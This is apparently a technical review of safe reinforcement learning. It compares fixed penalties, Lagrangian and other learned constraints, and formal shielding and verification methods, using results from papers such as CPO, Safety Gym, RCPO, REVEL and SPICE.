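Li and colleagues found a related problem when they trained simulated cars to overtake and to cross junctions without traffic lights. They first penalised collisions more heavily than less serious violations, as many driving studies do. The cars learned to drive off the road and take the smaller penalty rather than avoid the collision. The problem was worst when a car needed a series of actions to avoid a crash, because leaving the road was much simpler.

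Giving every accident the same cost of 10 removed the incentive to choose one over another. Ending the episode after an accident was also important, because when the simulation continued, a car that had left the road might stay there until time ran out, filling the agent's training data with useless examples.

This happened even though the agents were training under an explicit constraint. The constraint applied to the total cost, so an agent could reduce one kind of accident and cause more of another without exceeding the limit. Separate limits for collisions and for leaving the road would have ruled this out. A bonus for each step on the road would have discouraged leaving it, but could also have rewarded a car for waiting at the junction.

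Cars trained under a strict safety limit still exceeded it. Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 per episode, which allows one accident in 1,000 episodes if each counts in full. In 2,000 test episodes of overtaking, the cars trained with their method collided 99 times and left the road 4 times, about 50 times as often as the limit allows. The researchers attribute the poor overtaking results to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. At the intersection, the cars collided 12 times and left the road twice, still about seven times the limit.

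## Experiments comparing fixed penalties with learned constraints

The belief that constraints work better than fixed penalties is based largely on three sets of experiments published between 2017 and 2019. These experiments are weaker evidence than citations of them suggest, because two tested only three penalty weights each and the third tested none. Ray and colleagues, for example, cited the earliest as evidence that designers struggle to choose a penalty by hand.

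### An ant confined to a strip

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded simulated robots for running around a wide circle while limiting the time they could spend outside a narrow strip through its middle. In one version, Ant-Circle, the robot has four legs, the circle has a radius of 10 metres and the strip is 6 metres wide. Each step outside the strip has a cost of 1, and the limit is 10 per episode of up to 500 steps. There are no walls, so the robot can learn where the strip ends only from the cost.

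Their algorithm, CPO, improves the policy in small steps. At each step, it considers policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. This calculation produces a new penalty weight every time, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the weight it already has. Achiam and colleagues proved that after such a step the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most:

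√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy can change in one step, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With their settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995), the bound is about 5,600ε. Even if ε were 0.1, the bound would allow an excess of about 560, although a robot that stayed outside the strip forever would have a discounted cost of only 200. The proof therefore gives little assurance at these settings, and the case for CPO depends on the experiments.

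For comparison, Achiam and colleagues trained agents with TRPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, as CPO does, but has no constraint. They used fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ants earned high rewards but incurred "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, they avoided the cost but never learned to earn reward. CPO approximately met the limit and still earned reward.

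The reward formula explains the first failure. On the circle, the ant earns 10 points per step for each metre per second of speed. At a penalty weight of 1, it loses between 1 and 2 points for each step outside the strip. (The loss can exceed 1 because the researchers added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering the unsafe area within 20 steps.) An ant moving faster than 0.2 m/s therefore gains more than it loses, even outside the strip.

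The failure at a weight of 5 has a different cause. An ant running around the whole circle at 1 m/s would earn 10 points per step and lose at most about 8 on average, since about 81% of the circle lies outside the strip. Standing still was therefore not the best policy even at this weight. The agents probably got stuck because an ant that can barely walk earns little for moving and loses points whenever it stumbles over the edge. An oversized alive bonus trapped Walker2D agents in much the same way.

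The experiment shows that a fivefold change in the weight can turn a reckless agent into a useless one. But Achiam and colleagues did not test any weights between 1 and 5, which a designer would have tried next.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compares CPO with a Lagrangian method, which usually met the cost limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. In Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian method's cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then rose sharply because the penalty weight did not increase fast enough. In the tasks with a simpler robot, starting the weight at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the return.

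### Six robots with a torque limit

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared fixed and learned weights on six robots: the five from the standard walking tasks and Swimmer, which moves like a snake. To prolong the life of the motors, the robots had to keep their average torque below 25%. Their proposed Lagrangian method, RCPO, learned its penalty weight during training. The other agents had fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100, and every agent trained for a million steps.

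The table gives the average torque and the return. It leaves out the weight of 0.00001, which never brought the torque below 25%.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2D | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
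| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

RCPO did best on Swimmer, where it met the torque limit and earned about six times as much as the only other agent to meet it. On Half Cheetah, RCPO earned 1,547 points, while the agents with penalty weights of 0.1 and 100 earned nothing. But it exceeded the torque limit on Half Cheetah and, slightly, on Hopper and Walker2D. Tessler and colleagues say they count a result as valid only at or below the limit, yet they describe these three results as near feasible.

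On Walker2D, the agent trained without a penalty met the limit and earned 3,364 points, compared with 592 for RCPO. A Lagrangian method should leave the penalty weight near zero when the best policy meets the limit without a penalty. The RCPO agent may have used too much torque early in training, which would have raised the weight and kept the agent from learning to walk well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that Walker2D is an exception to their claim that RCPO outperforms fixed weights that meet the limit.

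On Ant, RCPO earned 2% more than the agent with a weight of 0.1. Both scores are close to the 1,000 points that an Ant can collect from its alive bonus in a full episode, so these robots may have been doing little more than standing. Half Cheetah has no alive bonus, so its penalised agents scored about zero instead of 1,000.

The Humanoid agents hadn't learned to walk either. With a bonus of 5 points per step, a return of around 600 is consistent with falling after little more than 100 steps. Only RCPO met the torque limit on this robot, but the robot it trained soon fell over.

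The fixed weights were also very far apart. On Hopper, Half Cheetah and Ant, a weight of 0.00001 left the torque above 30%, while a weight of 0.1 pushed it below 17%. Some weight between them may well have brought the torque to just under 25%, but the researchers tested none in that range, which spans a factor of 10,000. RCPO's own weight probably ended up in that range. It started at 0 and had a step size of 0.0000005, so even a million updates with the torque 13 percentage points over the limit would have raised it to only about 0.065.

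Tessler and colleagues gave another argument for learning the weight. An agent's return grows as it learns, so a penalty that suits a trained agent can overwhelm the small rewards of an untrained one, which then learns only to avoid the penalty. This is a good reason to start with a small weight and increase it, but a designer could also do that with a schedule set in advance. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 experiments tested such a schedule.

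### Eighteen tasks without a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues built the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019 to standardise such comparisons. Its three simulated robots are Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and objective comes in two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 tasks with hazards. The hazards include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

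The reward measures progress on the task. A separate cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, whichever hazard caused it. The researchers set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

The experiments compared five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. The table shows results as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over all 18 tasks and three training runs per task. "Excess cost" counts only the final policy's cost above the limit, and "cost rate" covers all of training.

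| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but most of the excess cost remained. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that breaks it, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods did better.

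This rule can favour a robot that does nothing. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian was almost perfectly safe but useless, with an excess cost of 0.021 and a return of 0.0. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of only 0.054. Unconstrained TRPO had a return of 0.688, so Doggo can learn these tasks. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained algorithms did poorly at learning to walk safely. On the Point tasks, where the robot doesn't have to learn to walk, TRPO-Lagrangian kept more than half of PPO's return with an excess cost of 0.014.

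The results also reversed the earlier ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods, even though Achiam worked on both studies. The 2019 version of CPO left out the learned estimate of future danger that the 2017 version had added to the cost, but this probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because CPO had nearly met the limits without that estimate in 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder.

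Researchers later often used Safety Gym to compare constrained algorithms. Its original experiments showed that agents that ignore the cost behave unsafely and that a learned penalty weight can prevent most of the excess cost. They included no agent with a fixed penalty, so it remained unknown how well a tuned fixed weight would have done on the same tasks.

### A learned penalty that beat the constrained methods

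Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported in 2023 that an agent with a learned penalty and no constraint had far fewer accidents than agents trained with CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian. They trained their agent using TRPO with the practical version of the Minmax penalty, which the agent calculates from its own value estimates. They averaged the results over ten training runs per algorithm.

For their main comparison, Nangue Tasse and colleagues altered a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals. In the original, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, at a cost of 1 per step. In the altered version, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Agents trained with plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned similar, high returns and crashed often. The Minmax agents crashed much less often but earned lower returns, which the researchers attribute to the reward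 for moving towards the goal. The researchers published the results as curves, without a table of failure rates.

Ending the episode at a collision made the task a poor test of constraints, because an agent can then incur at most one unit of cost per episode. The usual limit of 25 therefore has no effect. The researchers tested that limit in an appendix, but their main comparison uses a limit of 0, which they found worked best for the constrained algorithms.

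With a limit of 0, the Lagrangian weight rises after every crash and can never come down, because no policy has a cost below zero. The theorem on the zero duality gap also doesn't apply, since it requires a policy with a cost strictly below the limit. A limit of 0.05, which allows a crash in 5% of episodes, would have been a more natural choice, but the published results cover only 0 and 25.

The constrained agents crashed about as often as plain TRPO, which is strange because, under a limit of 0, the penalty weight should keep growing until the agent gains nothing by crashing. The constraint probably had little influence on their training, perhaps because one unit of cost per episode is a weak signal. On average, the 2019 benchmark found lower costs for TRPO-Lagrangian than for CPO. On its six Point tasks, the cost rate was 27% of PPO's for TRPO-Lagrangian and 51% for CPO. Nangue Tasse and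 colleagues say the benchmark found the opposite, and describe their own results as consistent with it.

The altered task also gave plain TRPO a fixed failure penalty of 1 point, in addition to the reward it lost when the episode ended. The experiment therefore compares a learned penalty with both a small fixed penalty and constraints, and the learned penalty was safer. The researchers tested a range of fixed penalties, from 0 to 5 points for entering lava, in a simpler grid task where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed down learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. This was the most thorough search for a fixed penalty in any of these studies, but such a search is much easier in a small grid than in a robot task.

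In another appendix, the researchers tested the Minmax agents on the original Point task, where the robot can leave a danger zone and continue. The agents still incurred less cost than the others but, in their words, struggled "to maximise rewards while avoiding unsafe states". The Minmax theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every unsafe state ends the episode. The constrained agents also had a different objective, which allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode and gave no incentive to reduce the cost below that limit.

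### Whether an adaptive penalty counts as a constraint

Whether these experiments support constraints or penalties depends on how one classifies a penalty weight that changes during training. Ray and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as using "adaptive penalty coefficients" and count them as constrained reinforcement learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also adapt a penalty during training, but they present their method, which needs only a reward, as an alternative to constraints. Tessler and colleagues use both descriptions, since their method, RCPO, enforces a constraint by adding a penalty to the reward.

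| Method | What the designer sets | How the penalty changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | a weight | it stays the same |
| RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian | a limit on average cost | it rises above the limit and falls below it |
| CPO | a limit on average cost | the algorithm recalculates it at every update |
| Minmax | which states are unsafe | it grows with the range of estimated values |

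RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the Minmax penalty all give the agent a reward minus a penalty at each step. In those terms, the 2018 experiment shows that an adaptive penalty can outperform a few fixed ones, and the 2023 experiment compares two ways of adapting the penalty. However, the designer specifies a constraint for RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian but not for Minmax, so by that criterion only the first two are constrained methods.

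The second classification is more useful for safety. A designer who sets a limit can measure the finished policy against it and see whether training succeeded. The Minmax method has no such limit. It is designed to minimize the chance of an accident, so a designer who would accept five falls per hundred episodes in exchange for a faster robot can't specify that tradeoff. But it spares the designer from choosing a limit, which García and Fernández considered one of the hard parts of using constraints.

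Both sides also define the opposing view narrowly. Ray and colleagues object to methods that use a single reward "kept fixed over the course of training", so their criticism doesn't apply to a penalty that adapts. Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to the reward hypothesis, which concerns maximising one given reward signal, but their agent's reward keeps changing until its value estimates settle.

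### Penalty baselines in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO, their combination of a Lagrangian weight and a squared penalty, against 11 other algorithms. The tests used five robots with speed limits and four navigation tasks based on Safety Gym. Every task had a cost limit of 25, and each agent trained for ten million steps, with five runs per task.

Three of the rival algorithms are penalty methods. P3O penalises only the part of the cost above the limit. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit. EPO trains a separate network to set the penalty. The table gives the return on six of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

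| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| Half Cheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| Car reaching goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
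| Point reaching goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. On eight of them, it also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On Half Cheetah, FOCOPS met the limit with a 43% higher return than CSPO. CSPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian was large on Hopper but only 3% on Ant. CSPO without its squared penalty is identical to PPO-Lagrangian, so the differences between the two are a reasonable measure of what the penalty adds.

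IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, usually by a few units. This is limited evidence against fixed penalties, because the penalty factors may have been poorly tuned. Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods need carefully tuned factors, yet they list a single factor for each method across all nine tasks, 10 for IPO and 20 for P3O. The same factor is unlikely to suit both a running humanoid and a car among hazards. For CSPO, they chose one setting for the speed-limit tasks (0.85) and another for navigation (0.3). EPO, which learns its penalty, met the limit on eight tasks and usually earned less reward than CSPO.

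None of these methods is the simple fixed penalty of 2017, which subtracts a set amount for each unsafe step. P3O and IPO both take the cost limit as an input, so a designer must already have chosen a constraint to use them. The comparison can therefore help show how best to enforce a limit, but not whether a designer needs one.

PCPO, a method from 2020, first changes the policy to earn more reward and then moves it back towards the nearest policy that meets the limit. On Ant, it kept the cost to 18.5 but earned only 1,729 points, little more than half of CSPO's return. CPO met the limit on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, which fits its poor results in Safety Gym.

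Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long agents took to return to the limit after exceeding it. CSPO recovered quickly compared with the other methods, but on Ant it still took an average of 3.6 epochs when the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy and 5.3 when it responded strongly. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so the robot was over the limit for roughly 70,000 to 105,000 steps at a time. The table, which averages the last 100 epochs, doesn't show these periods.

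### The alive bonus as a safety objective

In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) kept the alive bonus and its weight the same but changed how the agent learns from it. They trained the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid in Brax, a physics simulator, and ended the episode whenever a robot fell. They split the usual walking reward into a safety part, made up of the alive bonus and the reward for forward speed, and a second part, the penalty for effort. The agent estimated each part separately.

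An agent of this kind uses neural networks called critics to estimate how much reward will follow an action. These estimates tend to be too optimistic, because the agent picks the actions that look best and some of them look good only by mistake. A common remedy is to train several critics and subtract an allowance for how much they disagree. COP-Q subtracts these allowances in order, starting with safety. With the settings used for these robots, the estimates are:

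safety = μ_s − 0.71σ_s

effort = μ_e − 0.71σ_e × (ρ + √(1 − ρ²))

μ is the average of the critics' estimates, σ is their spread, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on safety and on effort. The safety estimate always keeps its full allowance. The allowance for effort shrinks when ρ is negative, because a critic that overestimates one then tends to underestimate the other. For Humanoid, ρ averaged −0.41, which halves the allowance for effort.

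Li and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ways of handling the disagreement. The table shows the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate for each part, shared critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower estimate for each part, separate critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower estimate for the total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
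| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

All four methods used the same bonus and the same weights, but Humanoid fell in more than 90% of episodes with three of them and in about 3% with COP-Q. How an agent estimates its future reward can therefore matter as much for safety as the size of the bonus. This makes the older experiments harder to interpret, since an agent with a fixed weight may have failed because the learning algorithm handled that weight badly.

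Part of COP-Q's advantage on Humanoid is faster learning, since a robot that falls in 97% of its test episodes hasn't learned the task. The researchers gave Humanoid a bonus of 1 point per step instead of Gymnasium's default of 5, and weighted the two parts equally throughout. They didn't test whether a larger bonus would have helped the other three methods.

COP-Q's safety part also rewards speed, so a robot that runs faster counts as safer as long as it stays up. Li and colleagues include speed because a fall ends both kinds of reward. They also say that the alive bonus alone is nearly always 1, so the critics' estimates would differ too little for the method to work. When they used only the bonus as the safety part and moved forward speed to the other part, COP-Q lost its advantage over separate critics, and training became unstable on Hopper and Humanoid.

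In a second set of experiments, they put a speed limit on the same robots and trained them with a Lagrangian weight. The alive bonus was again part of the ordinary reward, and speeding became the cost. A Lagrangian agent with a single cost critic exceeded the limit on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant because it underestimated future costs. More cautious versions met the limit but learned more slowly, especially on Hopper and Humanoid. COP-Q stayed close to or below the limit and earned higher returns than the cautious versions. These experiments had no fixed-penalty baseline.

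## Shields and verified controllers: proofs that cover training

An agent trained with bonuses, penalties or Lagrangian weights learns about a danger only after it has reached an unsafe state. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, try to prevent even the first accident. They give an algorithm a written rule and a model of the environment, from which it can work out which actions are safe before training starts.

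### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed a component called a shield between the agent and its environment. The designer writes a safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". For example, "the robot never enters the forbidden cell" becomes G ¬forbidden. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states, which must include everything the real environment might do but needs no probabilities.

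The algorithm then solves a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the rule is never broken. The states from which the agent can always win form a worst-case version of the viability kernel. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay within these states.

As an invented example, take a robot on a grid of nine cells. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The top right cell is forbidden. The cell to its left is icy, and whatever the robot does there, it may slide to the right. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

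1. Start with the eight cells that aren't forbidden.
2. Remove every cell in which each action might take the robot out of the set. This removes the icy cell.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. In each of the seven remaining cells, the robot has a move that keeps it among the seven, so the algorithm stops.
4. Block every action that might take the robot out of the seven cells.

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
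|---|---|---|---|
| Top | moving right blocked | icy | forbidden |
| Middle | nothing blocked | moving up blocked | moving up blocked |
| Bottom | nothing blocked | nothing blocked | nothing blocked |

The shield blocks 3 of the 28 actions available in the seven cells. Two of them lead onto the ice, which the rule doesn't mention. If the robot slides one time in ten, an agent that learns from a penalty will, on average, have its first accident on its tenth step onto the ice. Until then, it may learn that the ice is a useful shortcut.

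Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this kind of planning with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow could fill it.

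The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from a replacement. Penalizing the agent for the action it proposed may teach it to avoid unsafe proposals, but this isn't guaranteed. If the agent instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, it never learns to avoid them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

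Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The reported times to compute a shield were all 2 seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded agent with a crash penalty was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the highest reward, but the shielded agent did. Shielded agents often learned faster too, partly because the agent could update its estimates for several actions whenever the shield rejected one.

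*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent tool that produces the model automatically for a set of grid worlds. In its slippery lava world, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents slipped in only a few times. Those slips happened because the shields allow a small risk, up to a threshold the user sets.

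### REVEL: a neural network with a verified fallback

A robot's joint torques can take any value in a range, so an algorithm can't list all the actions and check each one. Verifying the neural network is also slow. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best available tools could not verify any of the networks from its tasks within half an hour.

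Their system, REVEL, verifies a simpler controller instead. This controller, g, divides the states into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Verification software finds a set of states, φ, that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that g never leaves. The neural network, f, chooses the action whenever all of that action's possible outcomes lie in φ. Otherwise g chooses it. REVEL repeats three steps:

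1. Start the neural network as a copy of g.
2. Train the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with g and φ fixed.
3. Fit a new simple controller to the behaviour of the combined policy, and prove it safe with a new set φ.

The agent starts in φ, and both the network's permitted actions and g's actions keep it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This safety proof holds whether or not the network has been trained, so it covers every policy used during training.

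It also requires a worst-case model that includes everything the real system can do, and an initial controller the designer already knows is safe. Anderson and colleagues built the models by hand from the physics of each task. Their safety requirements covered a limited time.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two other agents on ten control tasks. One was trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm, plus a penalty for safety violations, and the other with CPO, the constrained algorithm from 2017. Both of these agents broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. The penalised agent had fewer violations in five tasks and the constrained agent in four, and neither had any in the tenth. On a pendulum task, the penalised agent averaged 92 violations per run and the constrained agent 9,906. In car racing, the penalised agent averaged 4,956 and the constrained agent 22. These results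 give no general reason to prefer a constraint to a penalty for safety during training. Anderson and colleagues list no violation counts for REVEL and rely on the proof.

REVEL roughly matched or beat the penalised agent in seven tasks. In four tasks, it also beat a version of itself that never updated its first controller. In a cruise-control task, that fixed version braked earliest, the penalised and constrained agents hit the car in front, and REVEL braked late without crashing. However, in eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time finding and proving new controllers, and in one of them this took seven hours.

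### SPICE: proofs about a learned model

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) removes the need for a hand-built model. In each round, its system, SPICE, runs the agent in the real environment, learns a model of that environment from the data and trains the policy on simulated experience from the model. From the second round on, a shield based on the latest model checks every action in the real environment.

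The shield uses weakest preconditions, a technique from program verification that turns a requirement on a program's output into the least restrictive condition on its input. Here the program is the learned model, and the input is the agent's next few actions. In the paper's example, a car with a speed limit of 1 is travelling at 0.9. Each step changes its speed by 0.1 times the acceleration, plus an error of at most 0.01. Looking two steps ahead and assuming the worst errors, the car stays within the limit if:

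0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

The first acceleration, a₀, can therefore be at most 0.9, and the sum of the first and second accelerations can be at most 0.8. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1 and the car can't brake, the shield reduces it to 0.8, the closest safe value. If the car could brake on the second step, 0.9 would be safe.

The guarantee is now probabilistic. If the chance that the model's prediction is off by more than its stated error is at most δ_M at each step, the agent is still safe after i steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ_M)^i. With δ_M at 0.001, this bound is 99.5% after five steps. The theorem covers only the steps the shield looks ahead. If the same bound applied to an episode of 1,000 steps, it would be about 37%.

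Anderson and colleagues also give a formula for how much model error a designer can accept, but it can't be right. For a 1% risk over five steps, the formula allows a model that is wrong 98% of the time, while their theorem requires an error rate of at most about 0.2%.

They tested SPICE on the tasks from the REVEL paper and compared it with CPO and an agent with a learned safety critic, a neural network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation. The table shows violations during training and leaves out two road tasks in which no agent had any.

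| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

SPICE nearly eliminated violations in two tasks but had more than the safety critic in three. Anderson and colleagues average the per-task ratios and report 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the critic. Adding up the counts across tasks instead gives reductions of 66% and 44%.

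More than 4,600 violations remained. SPICE has no protection in the first round because it doesn't have a model yet. Later, it uses a linear approximation of the model that is accurate only near the current state, and it looks only a few steps ahead. The critic is meant to predict long-term safety, which may be why it did better in some tasks.

### Rules written in logic and enforced by reward

A designer can also use a temporal-logic formula to produce a reward instead of a shield. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) generates a monitor from each formula, a small program that reads the states as they occur and outputs a reward. If the agent breaks a safety formula, the reward is fixed at zero or a negative number for the rest of the episode.

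Their monitors can also measure how well the agent keeps a rule. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the pole's score falls from 1 when upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians (12°). The formula "always balanced" multiplies the lowest score so far by 4. If the pole leans halfway to its limit once, the agent gets at most 2 points per step from this formula for the rest of the episode. Humanoid's alive bonus, by contrast, stays at 5 points until the robot leaves the healthy range.

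Fixing the reward at zero after a violation gives the agent the same incentive as ending the episode. If its other rewards were negative, the agent would gain by breaking the rule, unless the reward after a violation were fixed even lower.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in three small worlds that DeepMind designed for safety research. They scored task completion from 0 to 100%, averaged over training. In Island Navigation, agents scored 77% with the graded monitors and 97% with the world's own rewards. The corresponding scores were 29% and 61% in Conveyor Belt, and 53% and 50% in Sokoban. Monitors that only judged formulas true or false did about as well as the graded ones. The scores don't show how often the agents broke a rule.

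*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) derives both a reward and constraints from formal requirements. Reaching the target earns a reward, and each safety requirement has its own cost and limit. Before adopting a new policy, the algorithm uses data from the old one to check, with high confidence, that the new policy meets these limits. The check allows some failures but reduces the chance of discovering a bad update by running it.

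### Penalising an action or blocking it

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, enforced the same rules both with penalties and by blocking actions in three Atari games. They wrote each rule as a pattern of forbidden behaviour and used a small state machine to track how close the agent was to completing it. One rule forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row, and another forbids "dithering", or moving back and forth. In *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, a third rule limits the horizontal distance between the ball and the paddle.

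The penalised agents lost a fixed amount of reward for each violation. For the other agents, the program checked the agent's preferred action and moved on to the agent's next choice if that action would complete a forbidden pattern. The table gives the average score, with violations per 100 steps in brackets. It omits a *Space Invaders* rule that no agent broke, even without enforcement.

| Game and rule | No enforcement | Penalty | Blocked actions |
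|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 272 (13.59) | 297 (0.45) | 302 (0) |
| Breakout, dithering | 272 (0.12) | 264 (0.0008) | 295 (0) |
| Breakout, paddle near ball | 272 (13.40) | 315 (6.15) | 218 (0) |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 2,250 (9.74) | 1,859 (2.71) | 1,927 (0) |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 (1.61) | 1,609 (0.08) | 2,285 (0) |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 605 (10.88) | 599 (5.39) | 587 (0) |
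| Space Invaders, dithering | 605 (0.53) | 595 (0.00) | 627 (0) |

Blocking actions eliminated violations in every game and led to higher scores than penalising violations in five of the seven cases. The clearest loss was on the paddle rule, where the agent with blocked actions scored 31% less than the penalised agent. But the penalised agent still broke the rule on about 6% of steps, so it kept much of the freedom the rule was meant to remove.

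The comparison of scores is slightly biased towards blocking, because Quint and colleagues chose the blocking settings that gave the highest reward but the penalty settings that gave the fewest violations. Several of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

Quint and colleagues trained agents with certain actions blocked, then removed the block. The *Space Invaders* agent then broke the rule against repeated moves 14.62 times per 100 steps, more often than an agent that had never had the rule. In *Breakout*, violations stayed close to zero. An agent never experiences the bad consequences of a blocked action, so whether it learns to avoid that action depends partly on chance.

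On simulated robots, Quint and colleagues tested only penalties. Half Cheetah started with 83 dithering violations per episode and a return of 1,555. A moderate penalty raised the return to 2,524 but left 62 violations, while the largest penalty cut violations to 17 but also cut the return to 639. For Reacher, a robot arm that must touch a target, a penalty eliminated excessive joint movement and slightly improved the return.

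They also used the state machine to help a Lagrangian method in Safety Gym. When the agent received the machine's reading of how close it was to a hazard as an extra input, its cost rate during training fell in 11 of 12 tasks. A formal rule can make training safer without blocking actions, though it offers no guarantee when used this way.

### What the proof covers

Quint and colleagues could guarantee zero violations without modelling the environment because the agent always had an action that obeyed the rule. In most physical tasks, avoiding an accident requires acting well before it happens, so the proof depends on a model. Suppose the cell below the forbidden one in the nine-cell grid is also slippery, but the abstraction omits this. The shield lets the robot wait there and the robot slides into the forbidden cell, even though the proof is valid for the grid in the model.

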